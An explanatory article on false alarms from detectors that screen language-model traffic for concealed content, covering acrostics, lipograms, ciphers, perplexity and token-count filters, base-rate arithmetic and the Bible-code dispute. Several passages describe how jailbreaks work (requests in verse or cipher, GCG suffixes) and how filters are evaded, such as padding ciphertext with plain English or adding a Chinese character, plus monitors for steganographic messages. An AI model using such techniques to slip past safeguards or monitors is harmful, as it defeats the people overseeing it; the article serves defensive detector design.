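# False alarms from concealment detectors on constrained and creative writing

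## What is a concealment detector, and when is its alarm false?

A concealment detector is any filter, classifier or probe that raises an alarm because a text appears to hide content or structure. Companies place these detectors around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to catch people who disguise harmful requests and models that hide messages in their answers. The sign of concealment may be a cipher, an encoded string, a run of invisible characters or a pattern in the choice of words.

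Poets, puzzle makers, novelists, programmers and bilingual speakers produce the same kinds of structure for ordinary reasons. If a detector flags their text and it contains nothing harmful, the alarm is false.

### Writing that follows a rule

Constrained writing is writing that follows a formal rule beyond grammar. Sonnets and haiku qualify in a mild way, though people mostly use the term for stricter games. In an acrostic, the first letters of the lines spell something:

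> A candle for each year,
> now blow them out.
> Nobody is counting;
> all of us are here.

The initials spell "Anna". In several of the Psalms, the initials follow the order of the Hebrew alphabet, and medieval poets used acrostics to spell out their own names or a patron's.

A lipogram is a text written without a particular letter. "A dog ran across our lawn at dawn" has no e, which is easy to manage for eight words but very hard for a book. Ernest Vincent Wright avoided the letter for some 50,000 words in his novel *Gadsby* (1939), and Georges Perec did the same in French in *La Disparition* (1969). Perec belonged to Oulipo, a group of writers and mathematicians who have invented and documented such rules since 1960.

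Ciphers appear in fiction as part of the plot. A detective opens a letter that reads "PHHW DW QRRQ", moves every letter three places back in the alphabet and gets "meet at noon". The reader is supposed to enjoy working out the message.

Code comments and mixed-language sentences can also cause false alarms, although they are not literary games. A code comment is a note in a program that the computer skips, such as "# Do not rename this file." Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, as in "Nos vemos at the station, and bring the umbrella, por favor." A crude filter can mistake either for concealment because both contain a part that some readers or machines will skip or fail to understand.

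Defenders look for concealment because studies have found that models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are written in verse or in cipher. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports this for poetry, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same finding for ciphers.

### Where detection happens

Detection can happen in four places, and a single message may pass through all of them.

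Input filters check a message before the model receives it. The simplest ones apply a fixed rule that does not depend on what the message means. The rule may be a list of forbidden patterns, a limit on unusual characters, or a ceiling on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

Trained classifiers are separate models that have learned from labelled examples to sort harmful text from harmless. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built one in *PromptShield* to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the model will process. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses classifiers against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mention in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the company's input classifiers are trained to block ciphers.

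The model's own refusal is also a detector. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model may decline an encoded request because of the encoding. Refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one is usually called over-refusal.

Monitors check a model's output or what happens inside the model. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tests an output monitor for steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. The monitor combines 17 measurements, most of them based on the probabilities that two small language models assign to the text, with a separate rule for suspicious characters. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic.

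*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sorts current safeguards against extreme misuse into five practices. Refusal falls under post-training, and the other detectors above fall under monitoring. This division matters because an operator can adjust a filter's settings in an afternoon, whereas changing what a model refuses generally requires more training.

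### Structure, purpose and harm

Anyone who designs or tests a concealment detector has to distinguish three questions: whether the text contains structure, whether someone put it there on purpose, and whether the hidden content is harmful.

The text alone can show whether the structure is there. Anyone can check that the first letters of the lines in the birthday poem spell "Anna". Purpose is harder to establish, because the first letters of ordinary lines sometimes spell a word by chance. The best evidence of purpose is often outside the text, in a title or in the request that prompted the poem. Harm depends on what the hidden content says and what somebody could do with it, not on how neat the pattern is or how much effort went into it.

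| Text | Structure? | On purpose? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping list whose initials happen to spell "camp" | Yes | No | No |
| The birthday acrostic for Anna | Yes | Yes | No |
| The detective's letter in cipher | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model's reply that secretly carries a stolen password | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector that flags the birthday poem has correctly found a pattern that someone put there deliberately, but the alarm is still false as a warning of harm.

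A detector that got better at finding acrostics would therefore flag more harmless birthday poems. Reducing false alarms of this sort requires some evidence about harm, from either the hidden content or the conversation around it.

It also affects how to read published error rates, because researchers define harmless text differently. The hidden messages in Dimgba and Williams's experiment are strings of bits from SHA-256, a standard function whose output looks random. These messages are harmless, but the monitor is supposed to catch them, and a false alarm in that study is an alarm on a response with nothing hidden in it. By that definition, flagging the poem for Anna would be correct. Jacob and colleagues instead count a query as benign if it contains no prompt injection, even if it is malicious in some other way. Both definitions suit the studies that use them, but neither false-positive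 rate measures how often a detector would stop a poem.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues test more directly whether refusals depend on harm. They put harmful requests and harmless ones on matching themes through the same encoding, then measure the harm gap, which is a model's refusal rate on the harmful requests minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. Because both sets have the same structure and purpose, a large gap means that refusals depend on the content of the request. A gap near zero means that the model refuses both kinds at about the same rate, however often it refuses overall.

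At least one developer has described its goal in similar terms. After researchers published their results on poetry, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, said the company was updating its filters to "look past the artistic nature of content" and find harmful intent, according to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025). The statement did not include a measurement of how the updated filters treat harmless poems.

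### Counting false alarms

A detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Most detectors give each text a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

Developers often choose an acceptable false alarm rate first, then measure how much the detector catches at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Jacob and colleagues compared detectors with each set to flag 0.1% of harmless inputs. Their own detector caught 65.3% of the attacks, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

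Limiting false alarms can let nearly all hidden messages through. Dimgba and Williams rewrote responses to destroy one kind of hidden message. When they rewrote every response, the intended receiver could no longer recover 103 of 104 messages in full. When they rewrote only the responses the monitor flagged, at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, they stopped only one. A more sensitive threshold gave better protection, but the system also altered 35 of 104 responses that contained no hidden message.

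Precision, the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful, measures how far to trust an alarm, which neither rate does. It matters to the person who has to review the alarms, while the author of a harmless poem has reason to care about the FPR. Precision depends on how rare harmful texts are, which no detector controls.

Suppose that a million messages reach a chatbot and that 100 of them hide something harmful. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags 95 of those 100 messages and 9,999 of the other 999,900. Of the 10,094 alarms, only 95 are true, so precision is about 0.94%, with about 105 false alarms for every true one.

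*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the share of harmful cases:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching all 100 harmful messages instead of 95 would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9% if the TPR stayed at 95%, but the TPR usually falls. With the rates that Jacob and colleagues measured, the same million messages would yield about 65 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 6%. For half of all alarms to be correct at a TPR of 95%, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

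The 100 in a million is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models can predict harmful behaviour, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of all queries in real deployments. At that rate, the same detector would raise 76,000 true alarms and 9,200 false ones, for a precision of 89%. But the 8% includes malicious queries that aren't disguised. The relevant rate for a concealment detector is the smaller share of queries that hide something harmful.

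This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and it predates language models. Dimgba and Williams cite Axelsson's 2000 paper on computer intrusion alarms, where the same arithmetic applies. Jacob and colleagues stress it especially for chatbots, because people who talk to a chatbot directly have little reason to plant an injection against themselves, so nearly all of that traffic is harmless by their definition.

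Measurements on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) confirm this arithmetic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that scored a random attack higher than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, the calculated precision fell to 0.4%.

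A pattern-matching rule can do even worse. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for agents that go off course, compared such a rule with a language model acting as judge, in a set where 8.1% of cases were bad. It reports that the judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases with an FPR of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alarms were right. The rule caught 86% with an FPR of 78%, and 8.9% of its alarms were right. Random picks would have been right 8.1% of the time, so an alarm from the rule carried almost no information. None of these tests used poems or puzzles, and the figures do not transfer directly to them.

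The FPR is also an average over whatever harmless texts the testers chose. In the study of hijacked agents, three of the detectors flagged hard negatives, which are harmless examples chosen because they look like attacks, more often than ordinary harmless cases. Acrostics and cipher puzzles are plausible hard negatives for a concealment detector. Suppose 1,000 of the million messages are harmless texts of this kind and the detector flags half of them. Those 500 false alarms add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall FPR, so an operator who watched only that figure would hardly see a change. The operator could notice the problem by measuring the FPR separately for each slice of the traffic, meaning a defined part such as poems, Persian text or source code.

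### After the alarm

Systems respond to an alarm in quite different ways. In the design that Jacob and colleagues describe, the detector blocks the query and the user gets a refusal. An operator can also pass the conversation to another model or, as Dimgba and Williams do, have software rewrite the suspicious text.

Some systems respond to an alarm with a second check. In one version of Anthropic's classifiers, a first stage that used little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, and the user noticed nothing unless the second stage also flagged it. The final version ran a probe first and, according to Anthropic, refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use, or about 500 in a million.

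Another possibility is human review, as in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), where Claude assesses each conversation after responding and attaches a priority score for human reviewers. At a false positive rate of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. Because the comparison is with another classifier, a cipher puzzle that both wrongly flag counts towards the 78%.

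If an input filter repeatedly blocks a user's requests, the user may also get a warning, then reduced access or a ban, as GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* explains. A novelist who spends a month on a story full of ciphers could set off the same filter every day.

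## How often does hidden structure appear in text by chance?

Any long enough text contains hidden words by chance. A detector that searches for acrostics will find some of them, and a short calculation gives a fair estimate of how many.

### Counting accidental acrostics

If each line of a poem opened with a word picked at random from ordinary English text, the first letters of four given lines would spell "soap" about once in 39,000 times. About 6.7% of words in such text begin with s, 7.6% with o, 11.7% with a and 4.3% with p, and multiplying these shares (0.067 × 0.076 × 0.117 × 0.043) gives the probability.

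A four-letter word can start on any of the first 17 lines of a 20-line poem. A detector usually searches for many words, each with its own chance, so the general formula is:

expected accidental acrostics = number of starting lines × sum, over all words searched for, of the product of their first-letter frequencies

Suppose an operator searches for ten alarming four-letter words in a million 20-line poems, none of which hides anything.

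| Word | Chance at one starting line | Expected hits in a million poems |
|---|---|---|
| stab | 1 in 18,000 | 938 |
| shot | 1 in 29,000 | 582 |
| riot | 1 in 40,000 | 423 |
| hate | 1 in 45,000 | 374 |
| scam | 1 in 65,000 | 263 |
| acid | 1 in 70,000 | 242 |
| meth | 1 in 140,000 | 122 |
| bomb | 1 in 179,000 | 95 |
| coup | 1 in 490,000 | 35 |
| kill | 1 in 2.8 million | 6 |

That makes about 3,080 hits, or one for every 325 poems. If poets had deliberately hidden one of these words in another 100 poems, only about 3% of all hits would be deliberate. With a list of 1,000 words that were on average half as likely to appear as these ten, the expected number of chance hits rises to about 154,000.

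Real poems will differ from these figures, because poets don't open lines with random words. Many lines begin with "And" or "The", and some poets repeat the same opening for a whole stanza. In prose, the first letters of lines also depend on the page width.

Scholars who search for acrostics have the same problem. *AcrosticSleuth* (Fedchin, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) presents a search tool that divides the probability of a string of letters as ordinary language, estimated with a simple language model, by the product of their first-letter frequencies. Long strings that read like language get a higher ratio than short words. The tool gave a low rank to MARS in the middle of Virgil's *Aeneid*, an acrostic that some critics consider deliberate because the passage is about war.

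The tool's best F1 score on the English part of Wikisource, an online library, was 0.59. F1 combines precision with the share of real acrostics found, and a perfect score is 1. So even a tool made to find acrostics misses many real ones or returns many accidental ones. Any deliberate acrostic counted as real in this test, harmful or not.

### More ways to read a text

Roman poets hid words in the last letters of lines as well as the first, in every nth letter and along diagonals. A cautious detector designer might want to search for all of these, forwards and backwards, but each extra way of reading makes a chance match more likely. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem.

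The table below uses the same ten words and a single 20-line poem with 40 letters per line. For diagonals and skips, the calculation uses the frequencies of letters anywhere in a word. It also assumes that last letters match about as often as first letters.

| Where the detector looks | Places to start | Expected hits per poem |
|---|---|---|
| First letters, downwards | 17 | 0.003 |
| First letters, both directions | 34 | 0.006 |
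| Last letters, both directions | 34 | about 0.006 |
| Diagonals, all four directions | 2,516 | 0.38 |
| Every nth letter, for every possible n, both directions | about 213,000 | 32 |

A detector that made the last of these searches would flag practically every poem it read.

The figure of 213,000 comes from a rule for evenly spaced letters in Thomas (1998), *Bible-Code Developments*, which divides the square of the number of letters in the text by one less than the length of the word. Thomas, a physicist, checked the method on 212,000 characters of *War and Peace*. He expected to find "Clinton" 18.7 times and found it 21 times, and he expected "Apollo" 128.1 times and found it 129 times.

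The method can also fail badly. In a 934-letter passage by Isaac Asimov, Thomas found "Nazi" seven times where he expected one, with odds of at least two thousand to one against it. The passage repeated the word "generalization", which contains n, a, z and i at every third letter. A poem with a refrain could produce a cluster of hits in the same way, and a detector that treated the letters as independent would count the cluster as strong evidence of concealment.

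### The Bible code

A dispute over the Hebrew text of Genesis provided the fullest test of such reasoning. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) reported in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* that related words spelled by evenly spaced letters often appear close together when the book is written out as a grid.

Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg accepted that words spelled by evenly spaced letters turn up in any long text, but claimed that related words lay unusually close together in Genesis. They measured how near each of 32 famous rabbis' names lay to his dates of birth or death, then compared the true pairing of names and dates with a million random pairings. They reported a significance level of 0.00002, meaning that chance would produce so strong a result about twice in 100,000 attempts. The rabbis lived long after Genesis was written, so a real effect would have been a miracle.

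The journal *Statistical Science* published the paper as a "challenging puzzle". According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, the editors did not mean this as scientific approval. The journalist Michael Drosnin then made the idea famous in his bestseller *The Bible Code*, and told *Newsweek* he would believe his critics when they found a prime minister's assassination encrypted in *Moby-Dick*.

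The computer scientist Brendan McKay took up the challenge in *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!* (McKay, 1997), which displays patterns for Indira Gandhi, Leon Trotsky, Martin Luther King, Abraham Lincoln and Yitzhak Rabin, among others. He attributes all of them to chance. He explains that the results look amazing because people underestimate how many things there are to look for and how many places to look.

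The patterns found in *Moby-Dick* were a good answer to Drosnin, who had no fixed rules, but they did not explain the experiment on the rabbis, which seemed to have them. *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) found that the experiment still left room for choice in its data. Rabbis are known by many names, nicknames and acronyms, in several spellings, and the 1994 experiment used fewer than half of those available. Two of the critics drew up another list, which kept 83 of the original names, dropped 20 and added 29. This list gave a one-in-a-million result in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis.

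Removing four of the 32 rabbis also weakened the original result's significance from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. McKay and colleagues then asked a historian who had not seen the list to choose names for the same rabbis. With those names, about 23% of random pairings did at least as well as the true one, even on the most favourable of four measures. The critics did not speculate about how the bias had entered the original data.

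If designers choose a detector's word list, permitted spellings and threshold after looking at the attacks they hope to catch, their results on those attacks will look better than they should. This mistake is easier to miss than searching in too many directions. To avoid it, designers need to test on fresh texts, with all these choices already fixed.

### Two conditions for a real message

William and Elizebeth Friedman had dealt with the same sort of claim decades earlier. The couple became leading American codebreakers, but they started out at a private laboratory where Elizabeth Wells Gallup was looking for messages from Francis Bacon in Shakespeare's plays. Gallup relied on a cipher that Bacon had invented. It represents each letter by a group of five a's and b's, which a printer can disguise as two slightly different typefaces (Sherman, 2010, *How to Make Anything Signify Anything*).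 The plays were printed so unevenly that sorting their letters into two typefaces was largely a matter of opinion.

In *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*, Friedman and Friedman (1957) accepted a claimed cipher only if the decoded message made sense and the method yielded a unique solution. The message has to be grammatical and mean something, though it may be a lie. The key has to be unambiguous and the rules have to apply without exceptions, so that two people working separately get the same answer.

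*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* gives an example that passes. In the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, printed in 1499, the decorated capitals that open the 38 chapters spell a Latin sentence saying that Brother Francesco Colonna dearly loved Polia. The sentence is good Latin, and the reader only has to take the capitals in order.

The more keys a decoder can try, the longer a message must be before an accidental solution becomes unlikely. Shapiro's *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims* calculates this length for several ciphers. If any letter can stand for any other, there are so many keys that a 25-letter text will probably have one false solution that reads as English. A cipher that shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed amount has only a couple of dozen keys, so the text can be much shorter. For example, eight enciphered letters in the margin of an early copy of Spenser's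 *The Faerie Queene* become "LO: LESTER", for Lord Leicester, when shifted 12 places. Shapiro puts the odds of an accidental solution at about 1 in 458,000.

An acrostic is also weaker evidence when a searcher has more places to look for one. A poem at the front of a sixteenth-century dialogue on love spells THOMAS SEBILLET, which scholars used to identify the pseudonymous author. By Shapiro's count, a searcher who checked the first and last letters of the lines in five such poems would have had ten places to look. But if the searcher could choose any of ten positions separately in each of the 14 lines, there would be 10¹⁴ combinations, and finding a name would prove nothing.

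Both conditions apply to any search for hidden text, including an automated one. To meet the first, a detector has to extract the whole candidate message and check that it reads as language, a much harder test than finding "riot" on a list. To meet the second, its designers have to fix the reading rule in advance and check that it doesn't produce rival messages from the same text. The search through every nth letter fails the second condition, since it would find about 32 words in an ordinary poem, with no reason to prefer any one of them.

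Another simple check is to run the same search on texts where nobody expects a message. Shapiro describes a scholar, R. H. Winnick, who found three lines in Shakespeare's *Sonnets* that each contain all the letters of "Wriothesley" twice, and took this for a reference to the Earl of Southampton. Winnick then found such lines about as often in sonnets by other poets, but he kept his theory.

### The governor's letter

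Chance is sometimes a poor explanation for hidden structure. In October 2009 Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, vetoed a bill by Assemblyman Tom Ammiano. The first letters of seven successive lines in the veto message spelled "fuck you", with a paragraph break between the two words. Schwarzenegger's spokesman called it a coincidence and said that with so many vetoes something like this was bound to happen.

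The published odds vary with their assumptions. Redmond (2009), in *The odds of Arnold's Fuck You*, quotes a local politician who gave every letter a chance of 1 in 26 and got about 1 in 8 billion. That overstates the chance of a coincidence, because few English words begin with k, u or y. Bialik, in *Cracking the Code Math for a Veto Message*, collected estimates based on real letter frequencies, ranging from 1 in 180 billion to slightly less than 1 in a trillion. The frequencies in *POL 345*, a university course exercise, give about 1 in 485 billion.

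All of these odds assume that the seven opening words were independent random choices, but no writer chooses words that way. The k came from "kicks the can down the alley", and Bialik notes that versions of this phrase had become standard in California politics. The odds also apply to only one set of seven lines, while Schwarzenegger had vetoed about 1,700 bills.

Coincidence is still unlikely after accounting for the other vetoes. If each came with a letter in which this phrase could start on any of ten lines, the chance of it appearing in any of the letters would be about 1 in 29 million. Including a thousand other insults, each equally unlikely, raises the chance to about 1 in 29,000.

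According to The Independent, the governor's office pointed out that earlier veto messages had spelled "soap" and "poet". Such accidents are to be expected, since with 17,000 starting lines and the hypothetical list of 1,000 four-letter words above, about 150 such words would appear by chance.

A low probability does not by itself show that a hidden message was deliberate. McKay searched an ordinary email from Bialik and found "measures" by reading every fourth letter backwards. He put the chance of that at about one in a billion, but did not believe Bialik had done it on purpose, because his program had searched for a whole dictionary of words and he would have accepted any striking one. Readers could find the governor's message without a dictionary or an unusual reading rule, because it ran down the left-hand margin. It also made sense and appeared in his veto of a bill by Ammiano, who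 had heckled him with a vulgar insult earlier that month, as NBC Bay Area reported.

A match on a short word is therefore weak evidence that anyone meant to hide something. A longer match, a fixed reading rule or some context would strengthen the evidence of intent, but none of these is evidence of harm. If the governor's staff planted the phrase, for example, it was rude to lawmakers rather than harmful. The deliberate acrostics that Fedchin and colleagues found include Thomas Hobbes's name in the opening paragraphs of *The Elements of Law*, Lewis Carroll's poem for Alice Pleasance Liddell, and the word SURVIVAL in a United States Army field manual. They also mention a Russian scholar whose paper in a government-funded journal contained an acrostic against Putin and the war in Ukraine. That message is long, grammatical and certainly intentional, so a censor's detector would be right to rank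 it highly, but people would disagree about whether it is harmful.

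## Do character and token filters misflag ciphers, lipograms and other languages?

The searches described above look for particular words. Another kind of concealment detector, which takes less compute, only measures how unusual a text's characters or tokens are. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

Some character and token filters flag nearly every cipher, including harmless ones, and some flag ordinary Arabic, Chinese or Persian text. These filters probably pass most lipograms, but the evidence for that is indirect.

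### Perplexity filters

Researchers proposed perplexity filters for chatbots in 2023 in response to GCG, a program by Andy Zou and colleagues that searched for strings of gibberish. When an attacker added one of these strings to a harmful request, chatbots that would normally refuse often complied.

Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The calculation uses the probability that a language model gave to each token, based on the ones before it:

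perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Here t is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model's average uncertainty at each token was equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG attack prompts and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, particularly ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols.

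As a remedy, they also measured length. GCG prompts are long because they add gibberish to a complete request, while the harmless outliers were often very short. A classifier that used both measurements caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules).

Taking length into account helps a user who types a single formula or a word of Welsh, but it would probably not help someone who pastes in a page of ciphertext, which is long and improbable like the attack. Alon and Kamfonas suggest trying their method on ciphers and on Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

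A filter can also measure perplexity in small windows. Suppose a message has 100 tokens: 90 of ordinary English, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and 10 of ciphertext, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The whole message has a perplexity of about 19, which is unremarkable, but a window that covers only the ciphertext has a perplexity of 5,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both the whole-text filter and the windowed one, using windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that only text with higher perplexity would be flagged. Both filters caught nearly every GCG attack. The windowed filter was also harder to evade. When the attack program tried to keep perplexity low, its prompts could almost always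 pass the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

On average, the whole-text filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of test prompts, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. For the windowed filter, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which of five language models supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues called losing about one harmless request in ten "untenable" and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

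In a later comparison in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a perplexity filter of the same design flagged only 0.62% of AlpacaEval prompts, about a tenth of the earlier rate, and none of the Python programming tasks in HumanEval. But hardly any text exceeded the filter's threshold, so it also missed 62% of GCG attacks and every prompt from five other kinds of attack, including harmful requests translated into other languages.

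So a perplexity filter's false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the scoring model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false alarms. The HumanEval result doesn't contradict this, since a stricter threshold could well have flagged some of the same tasks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested perplexity against a different attack, which raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts. Perplexity varied so much from text to text that any single threshold would have produced many false alarms or many misses.

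The attacks have changed too. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes perplexity filters as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes. When Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested one on fluently worded attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions*, it raised no alarm in 3,000 trials. Such a filter now offers little protection against fluent attacks but can still flag unusual writing.

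### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter aimed at ciphers. The filter divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and needs no probabilities.

The method depends on how a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, learns its vocabulary. It usually does this by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units of text and merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a huge collection of writing into a new token. It then repeats this step with the next most frequent pair. After many thousands of rounds, common words such as "the" and "question" have their own tokens.

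Ciphertext takes more tokens than ordinary writing of the same length, because the tokenizer has to build its rare letter sequences from smaller pieces. If every letter moves three places along the alphabet, for example, "the" becomes "wkh", which hardly ever occurs in English.

Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When each letter is shifted three places in the alphabet, the passage stays the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any text below a threshold, and the best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token.

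The test used about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, with each prompt encoded in five ways: with the three-letter shift, in Base64, in binary, backwards, and in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("l33t" for "leet"). It covered the tokenizers of four models. The filter distinguished plain prompts from encoded ones with over 99% accuracy for every combination of tokenizer and encoding.

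Perplexity did much worse on the same prompts. Scores from three small language models overlapped too much to separate plain prompts from encoded ones. One likely reason is that some encodings are quite predictable. Binary text, for example, contains only zeros, ones and spaces.

The accuracy figures also give an estimate of how often the filter flags plain English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. The simplest explanation is that the filter caught nearly all the encoded prompts and wrongly flagged the same plain ones each time. That would be about 160 of the 19,816 plain prompts, an FPR of 0.8%. The same reasoning gives 0.4% to 1.2% across the four tokenizers. These rates are several times higher than the 0.1% at which Jacob and colleagues compared their detectors, and real traffic might be messier than the prompts Zychlinski and Kainan used to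 choose their thresholds.

The more serious problem for puzzle makers is that flagging any encoded prompt counts as a success, even if the prompt is harmless. The encoded prompts are versions of the ordinary prompts, which include instructions about the video game Dota 2 and questions about science exhibits. About 1,000 of the originals come from a test of prompt injection, but there is little reason to think that most of the others were harmful. If the filter is meant to detect harm rather than encoding, it raised a false alarm on nearly every harmless prompt put through one of the five encodings. It would also flag a children's cipher puzzle or a joke in leetspeak, which Zychlinski and Kainan describe as common in online communities.

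### Arabic, Chinese and the second tokenizer

The filter no longer cleanly separates plain from encoded text when the plain texts include Arabic and Chinese. Both have so few characters per token that their scores overlap with those of encoded English.

A better tokenizer would not solve the problem for Chinese. Most Chinese words are one or two characters long, so even a tokenizer that kept every word whole would average about two characters per token, below the threshold of 2.92. That threshold suits alphabetic languages that put spaces between words. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, which also makes its words short, and tokenizers have probably been trained on less Arabic than English.

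As a remedy, Zychlinski and Kainan run the text through a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which was trained mainly on English. It processes text as bytes, the units computers use to store text, and a Chinese character takes three bytes. The tokenizer often has to split a character between two tokens, and each part, when decoded alone, appears as a placeholder symbol.

The filter can detect text in a non-Latin alphabet by decoding the tokens one at a time, adding up their lengths and dividing by the length of the original. For English, the decoded lengths add up to the original length, so the ratio is 1. The Chinese for "how are you?", 你好吗, has three characters but takes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so the ratio is at least 2. A ratio above 1 shows that the text isn't in the Latin alphabet and that a low number of characters per token isn't a sign of encoding.

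This worked for the Arabic and Chinese texts in the experiment. It should also help with other languages in non-Latin scripts, but at least two groups of writers could still be misflagged.

Languages such as Swahili and Zulu use plain Latin letters, so their ratio is 1 and the second tokenizer does not protect them from false alarms. If the first tokenizer was trained on little Swahili, it will cut Swahili words into shorter pieces than English ones. The experiment covered only English, Arabic and Chinese, so it does not show whether the average piece length in Swahili would fall below 2.92.

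Messages that mix scripts also pose a problem. An English message with one Chinese phrase has a ratio slightly above 1. If the operator exempts every such text, an attacker can evade the filter by adding a Chinese character to a ciphertext. If the operator requires a much higher ratio, some bilingual messages lose their exemption. The exemption also covers enciphered Arabic or Chinese. Zychlinski and Kainan leave those cases aside because they found no solid evidence that such attacks work.

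### One line of cipher in a long story

A filter that averages over a whole text usually won't flag it for containing a short cipher. Based on the figures from the King speech, about half of a text's characters would have to be ciphertext before its average fell below 2.92. In a 3,000-character scene from a novel, one enciphered line of 60 characters lowers the average only from about 4.8 to 4.7. The filter would still flag a puzzle page that is mostly ciphertext.

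An attacker can get an encoded request past the filter by surrounding it with plain English, which raises the average number of characters per token. For this reason, Zychlinski and Kainan also describe a sliding window that applies the threshold to every run of five tokens. At a threshold of 2.92 characters per token, the filter would flag any five tokens that together cover 14 or fewer characters.

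This would almost certainly catch the line of cipher in the story. It would also catch a hash in a code comment. Programmers often write comments such as "Fixed in commit 9f3c07ab51", where the hash at the end identifies one version of the program. The hash contains no words, so the tokenizer breaks it into short pieces. Serial numbers, web addresses and chemical formulas could also trigger it.

These filters can also misflag ordinary English. In Hamlet's line "To be, or not to be, that is the question", each word and comma should be one token, and a token normally includes the space before it. The whole line then has 41 characters in 12 tokens, or 3.4 characters per token, and passes. But a filter that checks five tokens at a time would flag the opening, "To be, or not", which has only 13 characters, or 2.6 per token.

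Zychlinski and Kainan demonstrate the window on one example of mixed text and give no false alarm rate. That rate matters because a text has almost as many windows as tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would probably trigger an alarm even if only one ordinary window in 100,000 fell below the threshold, and short words next to punctuation are far more common than that. An operator could require several low windows in a row, which would stop the filter from flagging Hamlet but not from flagging the cipher or a long hash.

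### What would happen to a lipogram

A lipogram's word choice is improbable, but its words are spelled normally, so a filter that counts characters per token should not flag it. For example, "A dog ran across our lawn at dawn" has 33 characters including spaces. If each of its eight words is one token, the average is 4.1 characters per token, and no window of five tokens averages below 4.0. A longer lipogram might need rarer words, some of which would split into two or three tokens, but this would lower the average far less than a cipher does.

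A lipogram could have higher perplexity because the writer has to avoid many of the words that are most probable under a language model. A lipogram without the letter e can't use "the", "he", "she", "we", "they" or any past tense ending in "-ed".

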